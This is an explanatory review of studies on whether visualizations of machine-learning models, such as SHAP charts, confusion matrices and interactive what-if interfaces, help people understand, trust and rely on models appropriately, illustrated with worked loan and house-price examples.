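# Do Visualizations of Machine-Learning Models Help People Understand Them, Alone and Together?

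## What do these visualizations show, and how can one tell whether they help?

A model visualization is a graphical display of a machine-learning model's behavior, results or training data, made to help people understand the model. Data scientists use them to check and repair models. Doctors, loan officers and others who act on a model's output may use them to judge whether to follow it. Model visualizations range in complexity from a bar chart about one prediction to visual analytics, in which a person works through interactive, usually linked, charts backed by computation.

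Many of these displays present an explanation, which is information about why a model gave an output. Research on explanations is called explainable AI. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science center Schloss Dagstuhl, summarizes a talk in which Stumpf recalled the field's aims as of 2016. An explanation was supposed to increase a person's knowledge of the AI system, be useful to someone without AI expertise, and result in appropriate trust. These aims all concern people, so testing whether an explanation meets them requires studies with people.

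### Models, features and predictions

Suppose a bank keeps records of past loans. Each record shows whether the applicant repaid and lists facts about them, such as age, education, weekly hours of work and occupation. These facts are called features. A learning algorithm uses the records to adjust the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit the known results, which produces a trained model. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) uses "algorithm" for a method, such as logistic regression, and "model" for the result of training with that method and specific parameters.

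The model's prediction for a new applicant may be a label ("approve" or "decline") or a number. In the example below, it is an approval score between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank approves applicants who score 0.50 or higher. The prediction is wrong if the bank approves someone who then defaults or declines someone who would have repaid.

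Reading the program rarely reveals why it produced a particular score. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to sort loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. It combines 200 decision trees, each a branching series of conditions. Nobody can hold all of them in mind at once, so a visualization has to summarize them and leave some information out.

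### The main displays

A feature attribution gives each input feature a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. Two methods, SHAP and LIME, supply most of the attribution charts in this literature. SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a base value, the model's average output over some reference group of applicants. It then reveals one applicant's features one at a time and records how far each moves the expected output. The size of a move can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. With four features there are 24 orders. With many features the full calculation becomes too slow, and practical versions take shortcuts: KernelSHAP samples, while TreeSHAP exploits the structure of decision trees. The contributions add up exactly:

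prediction = base value + sum of the features' contributions

LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to those outputs. The formula's weights are the attributions. They describe the model only as well as the formula approximates it for data close to the applicant's.

Take an invented applicant and a base value of 0.30. Age contributes +0.05, education +0.20, hours worked −0.10 and occupation +0.10:

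0.30 + 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.55

The score passes 0.50, so the bank approves. A chart would typically show four bars, three pointing right and one pointing left, with education's the longest. The +0.20 on education's bar is an average over all 24 orders in which SHAP can reveal the four features. Education might, for example, move the score by 0.22 when SHAP reveals it first and by 0.18 when SHAP reveals it last.

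These numbers describe the model, so the +0.20 does not mean that education causes people to repay loans. Education may have gone together with higher income in the bank's records. The −0.10 compares this applicant's hours with the reference group's, so working longer hours would not necessarily add 0.10 to the score. The chart also doesn't show whether the prediction is right, since a wrong prediction can produce similar bars. The +0.05 for age shows that the model uses age, but not whether a bank may lawfully do so.

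The explanation also depends on the method used. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues applied TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME to the same random forest, trained on the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applicants. For applicants with no checking account, LIME showed a strong push away from the label "bad credit risk" and TreeSHAP also showed a negative contribution, while KernelSHAP's value was close to zero. The researchers add that agreement between methods would not show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid. Their model was about 76% accurate on 300 test records.

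Other displays show what would happen if an input changed. A what-if curve plots the model's output as one feature varies. To draw the usual averaged form, the partial dependence plot, the software sets hours worked to 20 for every applicant in the data, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the model's outputs. It repeats this for 25 hours, 30 hours and so on, and joins the averages into a line. If the line rises until 40 hours and then flattens, additional hours beyond 40 don't change the model's average output. The average can hide opposite effects in different groups, and the procedure can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old surgeon.

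Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe a mismatch between the engineers who produce such plots and the decision-makers who receive them. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables or a partial-dependence display and believe they have given a clear rationale. The decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, and they read the plot as if it showed this. Paterakis and colleagues argue from experience with projects and did not count how often this happens.

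A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ in a case for the model's output to change. A point counterfactual gives a single value. For example, a declined applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if they worked 42 hours a week instead of 35. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 41 to 50 hours. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature-importance scores or no explanation. Only interval counterfactuals produced statistically significant gains over no explanation, both in people's understanding of the model and in their trust, as measured by their behavior.

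A confusion matrix is a table with the true results along one side and the model's predictions along the other. It describes the model's record over many cases and does not explain any single one. Say a bank tests its model on 100 past applicants, of whom 55 repaid and 45 defaulted. The model approves 46 of the 55 and declines 34 of the 45, so it is right on 80. The other two cells show the errors, which are 9 applicants it declined who had repaid and 11 it approved who had defaulted. An accuracy figure of 80% would not distinguish these two kinds of error, which have very different consequences for the bank and its customers.

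Many tools also include a scatterplot in which each dot is a case and similar cases lie close together. Because a case may have dozens of features, software must reduce the data to two dimensions to draw the plot, which can produce clusters that do not exist in the original data. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, reviewed 52 papers on visualization tools for machine learning and found such plots, including those made with the t-SNE method, in 16 of them.

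A dashboard shows several linked views on one screen. When a user selects the 11 bad loans in the confusion matrix, the same 11 applicants are highlighted in the scatterplot and their features appear in a table. This lets the user go from a type of mistake to the particular people the model makes it about. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) sorts 542 published techniques by the charts they contain. Scatterplots and similar projections appear in 294 and bar charts in 243, so the techniques mostly use familiar charts.

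A chart of model output can look familiar but show something unfamiliar. The axes of an ordinary chart show things a reader knows, such as years or dollars, while the axes of a model chart may show a quantity that exists only because of how the model works. A reader can easily see a bar of +0.20 without knowing what the number measures or who the comparison is with. *Model Literacy* (2026) argues that a reader may need to know the model's mechanism before the pattern means anything, and that evaluations which ignore this may blame the chart's design for a gap in the reader's knowledge of the model.

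### What counts as help

Researchers measure several outcomes, and a display can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

Researchers measure objective understanding by asking questions about the model that have right answers. In the loan example, a researcher could ask which feature contributed most (education), or whether a different applicant would get a score above 0.50. The second type of question, which asks a person to predict the model's output, is called forward simulation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people this way in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Participants saw line charts that highlighted the parts supposedly driving a simulated AI's classification, and guessed whether the AI would answer A or B. They had 20 practice trials with the AI's answer revealed afterwards, then 20 test trials without it. The score was the share of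 guesses that matched the AI's answers. The charts showed artificial data so nobody could succeed through prior knowledge of the subject.

Forward simulation tests only part of understanding. Baer and colleagues found that some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Stumpf and colleagues cite a scheme that separates what a system did, why it did so, and what it would do next. A person may know one of these without knowing the others.

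Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the model. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand the admission algorithm." These ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because people who feel lost may stop using a tool. But perceived understanding often differs from objective understanding, which must be tested separately.

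Trust is the attitude that a model is accurate and can be relied on, so more trust is desirable only if the model is in fact accurate and reliable. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues take their definition from Lee and See's work on automation, which describes trust as an attitude about whether an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of text explanations for science and mathematics problems, had participants rate the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale.

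Reliance is the behavior of following a model's output. Someone may follow a model they distrust because they lack time, or overrule one they admire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used a sequential procedure in at least part of the work. In this procedure, the participant answers alone, sees the model's answer and then gives a final one. Researchers can compare the two answers to see who changed their mind and in which direction. In a concurrent procedure, the model's answer is on the screen from the start. This is closer to many real jobs, but researchers cannot tell whether a participant followed the model or would have given the same answer anyway.

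Overreliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that people follow, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that they reject. Some studies look only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who supervise a system for spotting cyberattacks on drones, uses two such measures. Among participants who started with a wrong answer and got correct advice, it measures the share who switched. Among those who started with a right answer and got wrong advice, it measures the share who kept their answer.

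Error detection is noticing that a prediction is wrong, or that a model or its data has a systematic fault. For single predictions, a study can ask people directly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* asked, for each of eight problems, "Do you think the AI's answer is correct?" If a model is right in 80% of cases, a participant who always answers "yes" will score 80% and catch no errors, so a study has to report separately how many of the wrong answers people caught. For systematic faults, a researcher can plant a defect, or use a known one, and count how many people find it. Subramonyam and Hullman describe a scatterplot in a tool called DataDebugger in which the categories "knitwear" and "sweater" were heavily mixed, a pattern that can point to mislabeled training data.

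### When more reliance means worse decisions

An invented example shows why these outcomes need separate measures. A person decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from a model that is right on 80 of them. Without an explanation, the person follows the model on 76 of the 80 cases where it is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always yields the right one, so the person also gets the other 8 cases right, for a total of 84. The same person then decides 100 comparable cases with an explanation next to each prediction, and follows the model on 79 of the 80 cases where it is right and 16 of the 20 where it is wrong.

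| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 76 | 79 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 16 |
| Follows the model in all | 88 | 95 |
| Underreliance | 5% | about 1% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 83 |

With the explanation, the person follows the model in 95 cases instead of 88, but accuracy falls from 84 to 83. The person accepts three more correct predictions, which helps, but also four more wrong ones. A study that counted only how often people followed the model would report a success, and one that asked them how much they trusted it probably would too.

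Whether an explanation seems to help also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the model were right on 95 of the 100 cases and the person's rates of overreliance and underreliance shifted as before. Correct decisions would rise from about 92 to about 95, because there would be few wrong predictions to accept. An explanation that makes people more compliant therefore looks good with an accurate model and bad with a mediocre one, even though in neither case do people get better at telling good predictions from bad. Raees and Papangelis treat the ability to tell them apart, and to act on the difference, as the mark of appropriate reliance.

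The pattern in the table is plausible. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites studies of large language models in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect responses. Those studies involved a language model's answers rather than charts, so they are only indirect evidence.

### Why praise from a few experts is weak evidence

Much of the published support for model visualizations comes from studies in which a few specialists try a tool and comment on it. The evaluation of XALIGN is a recent, candidly reported example. The tool shows heatmaps from several attribution methods side by side, overlaid with squares that indicate how often each range of a feature's values occurs in the model's decision rules. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues recruited two visualization experts and one meteorological data expert. After an introduction to the tool, each expert used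 it in one think-aloud session with a model trained on weather data, then rated a set of statements.

All three strongly agreed that they would use the visualization for other datasets. All agreed that they could identify the features driving the prediction and that the visualization would help them avoid over-trusting a model. One agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who had less background in explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules to the attributions.

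Three participants would gladly use a tool for understanding models, but two of them could not say that they understood the model's prediction. The claim about over-trust was based on participants' forecasts of their own behavior, and the evaluation did not measure whether the display changed what they did when the model was wrong. It also had no comparison condition, so we can't tell whether a plain bar chart would have worked as well. The sample was small too. If only half of all such experts would agree with a statement, three picked at random would all agree one time in eight. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and name both the small sample and the missing comparison as limitations. The evaluation was useful for design, because participants wanted to compare classes side by side and the team added a view for that.

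Evaluations like this are normal in the field. *RAGExplorer* (2026) presents a dashboard for diagnosing systems in which a language model looks up documents before answering. Four experts judged it. Two had already taken part in the study that shaped its design, and the researchers guided all four through prepared case studies. Subramonyam and Hullman found that several of the 52 papers they reviewed relied on the same few experts for both design and evaluation, and that in three papers the authors themselves served as the experts. All 52 offered a case study or usage scenario, but only 8 measured users' performance, and only 19 described or quantified how a change prompted by the tool affected the model. Subramonyam and Hullman argue that such a case study is like an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help once but not that it helps on average compared with what experts would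 do without it. Their selection left out papers focused on trust and on downstream use of models, so the wider literature may contain proportionally more user tests. However, Chatzimparmpas's larger collection shows a similar lack of testing, since 196 of its 542 techniques had no evaluation and 27 had a comparative one.

Controlled experiments are rare in visual analytics for understandable reasons. They need people to do the same task under conditions that differ in one respect, but analysts using a dashboard all work differently. *Complex Cognition* (2026) attributes the rarity to this difficulty, and points out that forcing everyone to follow one method may leave some users unable to finish. Interviews and case studies do show how a tool fits into someone's work. Specialists are also scarce and busy. In *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey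 of systems that let people work with charts through a language model, 25 of 48 papers included a user evaluation, with a median of 12 participants.

The record of testing with people looks worse outside visualization. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The figure is almost certainly too low, because a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found evaluations with users in about one in five. Even that is a small share for a field whose central claim is about human understanding.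 The tests were also often weak, as some papers relied on two or three domain experts and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

Asking people whether they like an explanation can fail to show whether it helps them, however many people are asked. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had online workers solve chess puzzles with advice from an AI agent. One group got no explanations, a second got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones that named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking a king and a rook at once. Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who had received useful explanations scored higher on the test than those who had received empty ones (0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that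 combined speed and few moves).

In the chess study, the useful explanations did not significantly beat having none at all (0.110), and the test scores come from only the 70 people left after Shymanski and colleagues filtered out unfinished and careless attempts. The survey had about 30 people per group, so it could have missed moderate differences in satisfaction. The explanations were also written sentences about chess moves, so the study is only indirect evidence about charts. It does support the wider complaint that much of the literature judges explanations by satisfaction questionnaires, when tests of people's mental models would be less subjective and easier to compare across studies. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) makes the same complaint in its review of earlier surveys. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adds that very few studies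 check whether a questionnaire item measures the property it is meant to measure.

The most informative studies compare a visualization with something else, use questions that have right answers, and include cases where the model is wrong. Expert interviews can still explain the results.

### One person, an AI helper, or a group

People view model visualizations in three arrangements. In the most common one in research, a person examines the display alone. What they understand or overlook depends on the display and on what they already know.

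In a second arrangement, an AI system helps the person read the display, for example by describing a chart in words or answering questions about it. The experts who tried XALIGN suggested a written summary for users without a background in explanation methods. This system is separate from the model being examined, and either can be wrong. Its description may correct a misreading or add a mistake that wasn't in the chart. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested this arrangement directly by having 128 participants rate visualizations with and without explanations from a language model that can process images. It measured perceived understanding and perceived trust, so the effect on objective understanding remains unknown.

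In the third arrangement, several people work together, often around a shared visualization, which is a display they can all see and, in some designs, control. A group can pool its members' knowledge, so a meteorologist and a data scientist might together make sense of a chart that neither could read alone. But a group can also achieve less than its members' combined abilities would allow, a shortfall called process loss. For example, if three people would find ten different faults in a model between them when working separately, but report only seven in discussion, the process loss is three faults. To measure it, a study must compare the group with the pooled results of people working separately, not only with a single person.

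Direct evidence becomes much scarcer from the first arrangement to the third. Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed 52 papers, and none evaluated collaborative analysis. Most of what researchers know about groups comes from related tasks, such as analyzing ordinary data or deciding together whether to take an AI system's advice. Like group work on a model visualization, these tasks involve discussion and division of labor. But groups analyzing ordinary data have no model to understand, and groups deciding whether to take AI advice may have no chart to read.

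## Do people read model visualizations correctly?

People usually read the simplest facts off a model visualization correctly, such as which feature mattered most. They do worse when they have to combine several values, and many draw conclusions that the chart does not support. The main studies tested this directly by asking individuals questions with right answers about charts of a model's behavior or errors.

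### Three ways to draw the same numbers

The SHAP software can draw the contributions to a single prediction in several ways. For the loan applicant whose score rose from a base value of 0.30 to 0.55, a bar chart starts every feature's bar from a shared zero line. A waterfall plot joins the bars into a chain. Age raises the score from 0.30 to 0.35, education raises it to 0.55, hours worked lowers it to 0.45, and occupation brings it back to 0.55. A force plot puts all the contributions on one line. The three positive ones fill the stretch from 0.20 to 0.55 and the negative one fills the stretch from 0.55 to 0.65, so the two blocks meet at the prediction. The waterfall and force plots show that SHAP's numbers add up exactly, a property called additivity, which a reader of the bar chart has to know already.

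In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) expected the two more elaborate charts to help. They trained a model on data from the 1970s to predict Boston house prices from 12 features, such as crime rate and number of rooms. Their first experiment had 267 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the three charts, one for each of two houses, and answered nine questions about each chart. Two questions were about the size of the features' contributions, four were about their direction, and three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features on the price.

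Converting the coefficients of their regression into percentages gives these approximate scores for a typical participant:

| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of contributions | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Neither alternative beat the bar chart overall. The force plot lowered scores by about six percentage points across all nine questions, and participants found it less informative. It did worst among people who saw it first. Those who saw it second may have learned how to read it by working with one of the other charts first.

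The waterfall plot scored higher on additivity, but the difference was not statistically significant overall. It did slightly better than the bar chart on direction and additivity only when participants saw it second. Collaris and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they may have missed a small advantage for the waterfall plot.

The low scores on direction and additivity are partly due to how the questions were designed. Several required participants to select every correct answer, and one asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a given amount. Counting larger sets as correct would have raised that question's score to 52%. Leaving out the two questions with the lowest scores did not change the comparison between charts.

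A second experiment, with 279 new participants, tested whether odd design choices had lowered scores on the elaborate charts. The standard waterfall plot reads from bottom to top, and the standard force plot puts positive contributions on the left. Collaris and colleagues reversed both, but scores did not notably improve. The gap between the force plot and the other charts seemed to shrink, though the evidence for that was weak. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts. They also note that only the force plot had a horizontal layout, which may partly explain its poor result.

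Familiarity with charts made no significant difference to scores in either experiment, and cognitive skill had only small, inconsistent effects. Among all 546 participants, people with higher cognitive skill did somewhat better on additivity questions with a bar chart, but not with a waterfall plot. The measures and sample don't fully support Collaris and colleagues' conclusion that their advice applies to all users. Participants rated their own familiarity with charts, and the study measured "cognitive skill" by whether they said they enjoyed difficult thinking, not by how well they did it. Everyone in the sample also had a degree.

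Participants who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in how people perceive AI explanations. People with and without an AI background both placed unwarranted faith in numbers, and those with the background did so more. This evidence is indirect because it concerns perceptions, not scores on a chart-reading test.

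### Reading more into a chart than it contains

In one of the questions with the lowest scores, Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price if a given feature increased. SHAP charts do not show this, so the correct option was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants said that the price would rise or fall.

Suppose, for example, that a house is in an area with little crime, and the crime rate contributes +$2,000 to its predicted price. The bar points right because the area's crime rate is low. A reader who takes the bar to mean that more crime would raise the price has the relationship backwards. Another reader may answer that the price would fall if crime rose, because crime makes houses cheaper. That is a sensible view about houses, but the chart doesn't show that the model would respond this way. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants relied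 on this kind of common sense. Paterakis and colleagues had described the same misreading among decision-makers, and the 91% suggests that it is widespread.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to study such mistakes. The researchers showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four explanations of models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly accurate, so inaccurate explanations could not cause wrong answers. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

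Two of the explanations were charts. A bar chart ranked the features by their importance to the model as a whole. A decision surface showed how the prediction for one person changed with two features, with that person's other measurements held fixed. When the chart gave enough information to judge a statement, 68% of participants judged it correctly with the bar chart and 85% with the decision surface. Far fewer noticed when the chart didn't give enough information. The regression results imply that about 20% noticed with the bar chart and 24% with the decision surface.

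Choosing among the three options at random would have produced 33%, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the participants' answers. Many read information into the charts that wasn't there. For example, one statement said that BMI and glucose, the two features shown on a decision surface, were the most influential of the seven. The chart gave no grounds for this, because the researchers had picked the two features at random from those the model used. With the bar chart, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than people who recognized that they couldn't tell.

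The wording of a single statement could have shifted the exact percentages, because each participant judged only one statement of each kind per explanation. People taking a test may also avoid "cannot infer" because they expect every question to have an answer. Still, Collaris and colleagues found the same mistake with a different model, different charts and a better-educated sample.

People can also complete tasks with these charts and be satisfied with them without noticing their limits. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested partial dependence plots, SHAP and a measure of feature importance with 20 people, using software for building models without programming. At least 80% succeeded at each task. Novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts were more critical of whether they were sufficient and complete. Xuan and colleagues found that lay readers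 often fail to notice what an explanation omits, which is a reason to take the experts' criticism seriously.

One possible remedy is to show a second explanation that answers the question readers are likely to get wrong. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing pairs of explanations this way while avoiding repetition between them. In the house example, a what-if curve beside the bar chart could show how the prediction would change with the crime rate, which the bar does not show.

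### Mixing up two kinds of error

Charts of a model's errors cause a different difficulty. A false positive is a case that the model puts in the class it is looking for, although the case does not belong there. A false negative does belong in that class, but the model misses it. Here is the confusion matrix for the bank's 100 past applicants, with "repay" as the class that the model is looking for:

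| | Predicted: repay | Predicted: default |
|---|---|---|
| Actual: repay | 46 | 9 |
| Actual: default | 11 | 34 |

The 11 bad loans are false positives, and the 9 good customers the bank declined are false negatives. A reader who mistakes the rows for predictions and the columns for actual results will swap the two numbers and think the bank made 9 bad loans instead of 11.

The terms also depend on what the bank is looking for. If it wants to detect defaulters, "default" becomes the positive class. The 11 bad loans are then false negatives, even though the model and the applicants are the same.

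A manager who confuses the two errors could raise the approval threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 when the bank's real problem is that it declines too many good customers. The higher threshold would tend to prevent bad loans, but it would also turn away more people who would have repaid.

In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2018) observed 18 people working with charts of this kind. Six were machine-learning practitioners, six had mathematical expertise but did not practice machine learning, and six had neither background. Twelve of the 18 had difficulty with terms such as "false positive", and ten had trouble with the direction of errors, meaning which class a case really belonged to and which the model gave it. Each problem affected some of the machine-learning practitioners. Some participants thought that "positive" described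 a case's actual class, when it describes the model's prediction. Others found it strange to call cancer the positive class.

Each person used one of three displays, with six people per display. Five of the six who used the confusion matrix confused false positives with false negatives because they mixed up rows and columns. Large headings identified the actual and predicted classes, but the rows and columns had the same class names. These matrices covered several classes, which makes them harder to read than the bank's table.

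The second display was the ROC curve, which shows two rates at each threshold. In the bank's case, the true positive rate is the share of good customers it approves (46 of 55, or 84%), and the other rate is the share of defaulters it approves (11 of 45, or 24%). Some participants misread the true positive rate as the share of approvals that turned out well, which is 46 of 57, or 81%. The difference is small here but can be large. If there were ten times as many defaulters and the bank approved the same share of each group, it would approve 110 defaulters, and only 46 of its 156 approvals, or 29%, would turn out well. The ROC curve would stay the same because it doesn't show the size of each class.

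The researchers designed the third display, a bar chart called Classee, to prevent these confusions. For the bank, one bar would show the people who repaid, with the 46 approved applicants above a horizontal line and the 9 declined ones below it. A second bar would show the people who defaulted, with 11 approved above the same line and 34 declined below. Position and color both separate the actual class from the predicted one, and each bar's length shows the size of its class.

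In a longer 2019 article on the same experiment, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman also report the participants' answers to 15 tasks. When the model had only two classes, both expert groups made almost no mistakes with any display. People with neither background made more, and those who used the table of error counts were overconfident. With several classes, most answers were wrong on tasks about how the errors would affect future results. Classee users gave few wrong answers once they had got used to the chart, but wrong answers remained common with the other two displays.

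These comparisons are only suggestive, because just two people from each background used each display and the team was testing its own design. The researchers also admit that their color scale for the table made differences within a column hard to see. The interviews are more useful than the scores because they show how the mistakes arise and point to simple fixes, such as writing "actual" or "classified as" in every row and column label. The later and much larger experiments by Collaris and colleagues also support using plain bars over more specialized formats, but they tested charts of feature contributions, not of errors.

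### Charts or words

In 2021, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert found that lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with textual ones, so a designer who followed their preference would have chosen the less effective format. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues later evaluated a visual explanation, a textual one and a combination of the two for health recommendations.

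Text had no clear advantage over charts in Xuan and colleagues' experiment. One of their four explanations was a written counterfactual, which described a change in a person's measurements that would alter the prediction. With it, 53% of participants correctly judged the statement it gave enough information to judge, fewer than with either chart. But 39% recognized what it did not give enough information to judge, more than with either chart. The counterfactual also contained different information from the charts, so this was not a clean comparison of text and charts. Xuan and colleagues chose to present each type of explanation in its most common form because forcing all of them into one format would have made some harder to understand.

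How much text helps may also depend on how hard the chart is to read. In the study by Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues, people without a technical background struggled to interpret ROC curves visually, so they relied mainly on the written instructions to find the right threshold. By contrast, one participant using Classee found the explanations harder to understand than the graph.

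## Does being able to interact with an explanation improve understanding?

Interaction can help people learn how a model's output responds to its inputs, though it takes them longer. It has not reliably helped them decide whether a particular prediction is right. Nearly all the evidence is direct, because it comes from individuals using explanations of a model, but two experiments used ordinary charts instead.

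### What interaction adds

An interactive display lets users test what-if questions that they can't settle with a SHAP chart. Suppose a loan officer suspects that working longer hours would raise a declined applicant's approval score. The officer moves a slider from 35 hours a week to 42, and the score rises from 0.47 to 0.51. If the score had stayed at 0.47, the officer would have learned that the guess was wrong.

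Other controls don't change the inputs. A filter might show only the 9 good customers the bank declined, or hide all but the largest contributions to a score. Details on demand are extra facts that appear when a user points at or clicks on something. Some systems also let users choose the kind of explanation, and others answer questions about it in conversation. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) presents an interface that offers four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, and lets users control the content and format. The paper evaluates the interface through interviews.

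The argument for interaction is that people learn by testing their own guesses. With interactive controls, readers can explore the feature that puzzles them instead of being limited to the question the designer of a static chart had in mind.

But unguided exploration can also mislead. The loan officer who gets an approval at 42 hours may conclude that hours matter most, without having tried changing education. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, point out that users also use some of their attention to work out the controls. They may learn to operate the display without learning how the model works. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* adds that access to richer information does not guarantee that people will understand it.

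### University admissions and car insurance

The best evidence that interaction improves understanding comes from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 199 online participants tried to work out how an algorithm judged applicants to a master's program. The algorithm was a simple linear model that used facts such as test scores to assign each applicant one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

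Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups. A control group saw only a list of the facts that the algorithm considered. The other four groups each used a different interface that showed applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two interfaces were interactive, so participants could change a profile and watch the decision update. The other two were static, so participants could only browse ready-made profiles. One interactive and one static interface also had a bar chart showing how the weighted facts added up to the decision. The researchers call the interfaces with the chart white-box, because they reveal the algorithm's workings, and those without it black-box.

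Participants then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions asked which of two changes would help an applicant more, and others asked what the algorithm would decide about a new profile. Three questions hid a feature's name so that nobody could answer them from common sense, such as by assuming that high grades help. The group averages below come from the researchers' regression results.

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent |
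|---|---|---|
| Control (list of facts) | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added about two correct answers and the white-box chart about one. Both gains seem to be relative to a baseline that combines the control group with the static black-box group. Compared with its own static version, each interactive interface added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and took a little over four minutes longer to use. The white-box chart added only 0.6 to 0.8. Interaction still clearly helped, but the case for the chart is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

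Some of the gain may come from looking up answers. Cheng and colleagues describe the time measure as time spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz, so participants apparently still had the interfaces during the quiz. Someone with an interactive interface could answer a question about a change by making the change. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the person could predict the algorithm's decisions without the tool.

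Perceived understanding followed a different pattern. People with the interactive interfaces rated their understanding about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than people with the static ones. The white-box chart made no significant difference to these ratings, perhaps because it showed people how complicated the algorithm was. People who reported more technical knowledge also felt they understood the algorithm better, but they did not score significantly higher.

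Trust did not differ significantly between any of the five groups. Some participants wrote that they disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision, or thought that a person would allow for exceptions. Knowing how the algorithm weighed test scores would not answer either objection. The interfaces also didn't show how often the algorithm's decisions were good, so understanding it better gave people no obvious reason to trust it more.

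A later study, *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022), did not find the same gain in understanding. In a laboratory, 80 people examined the price that a model set for a fictional customer's car insurance. Every participant saw a card for each feature with its SHAP contribution. Half of them could also sort the cards and open a page for each feature showing the price at other values. One page showed that a price of about €187 would fall to €144 with one car model and rise to €237 with another.

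Participants judged 22 statements about the explanation. Those with the exploration features got 14.7 right on average and those without them got 15.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Exploration did raise satisfaction, from 4.1 to 4.5 on a six-point scale. A gain in proportion to the one in the admissions study would be about three statements. Although this study was small, its scores varied little enough to make a gain of that size very unlikely.

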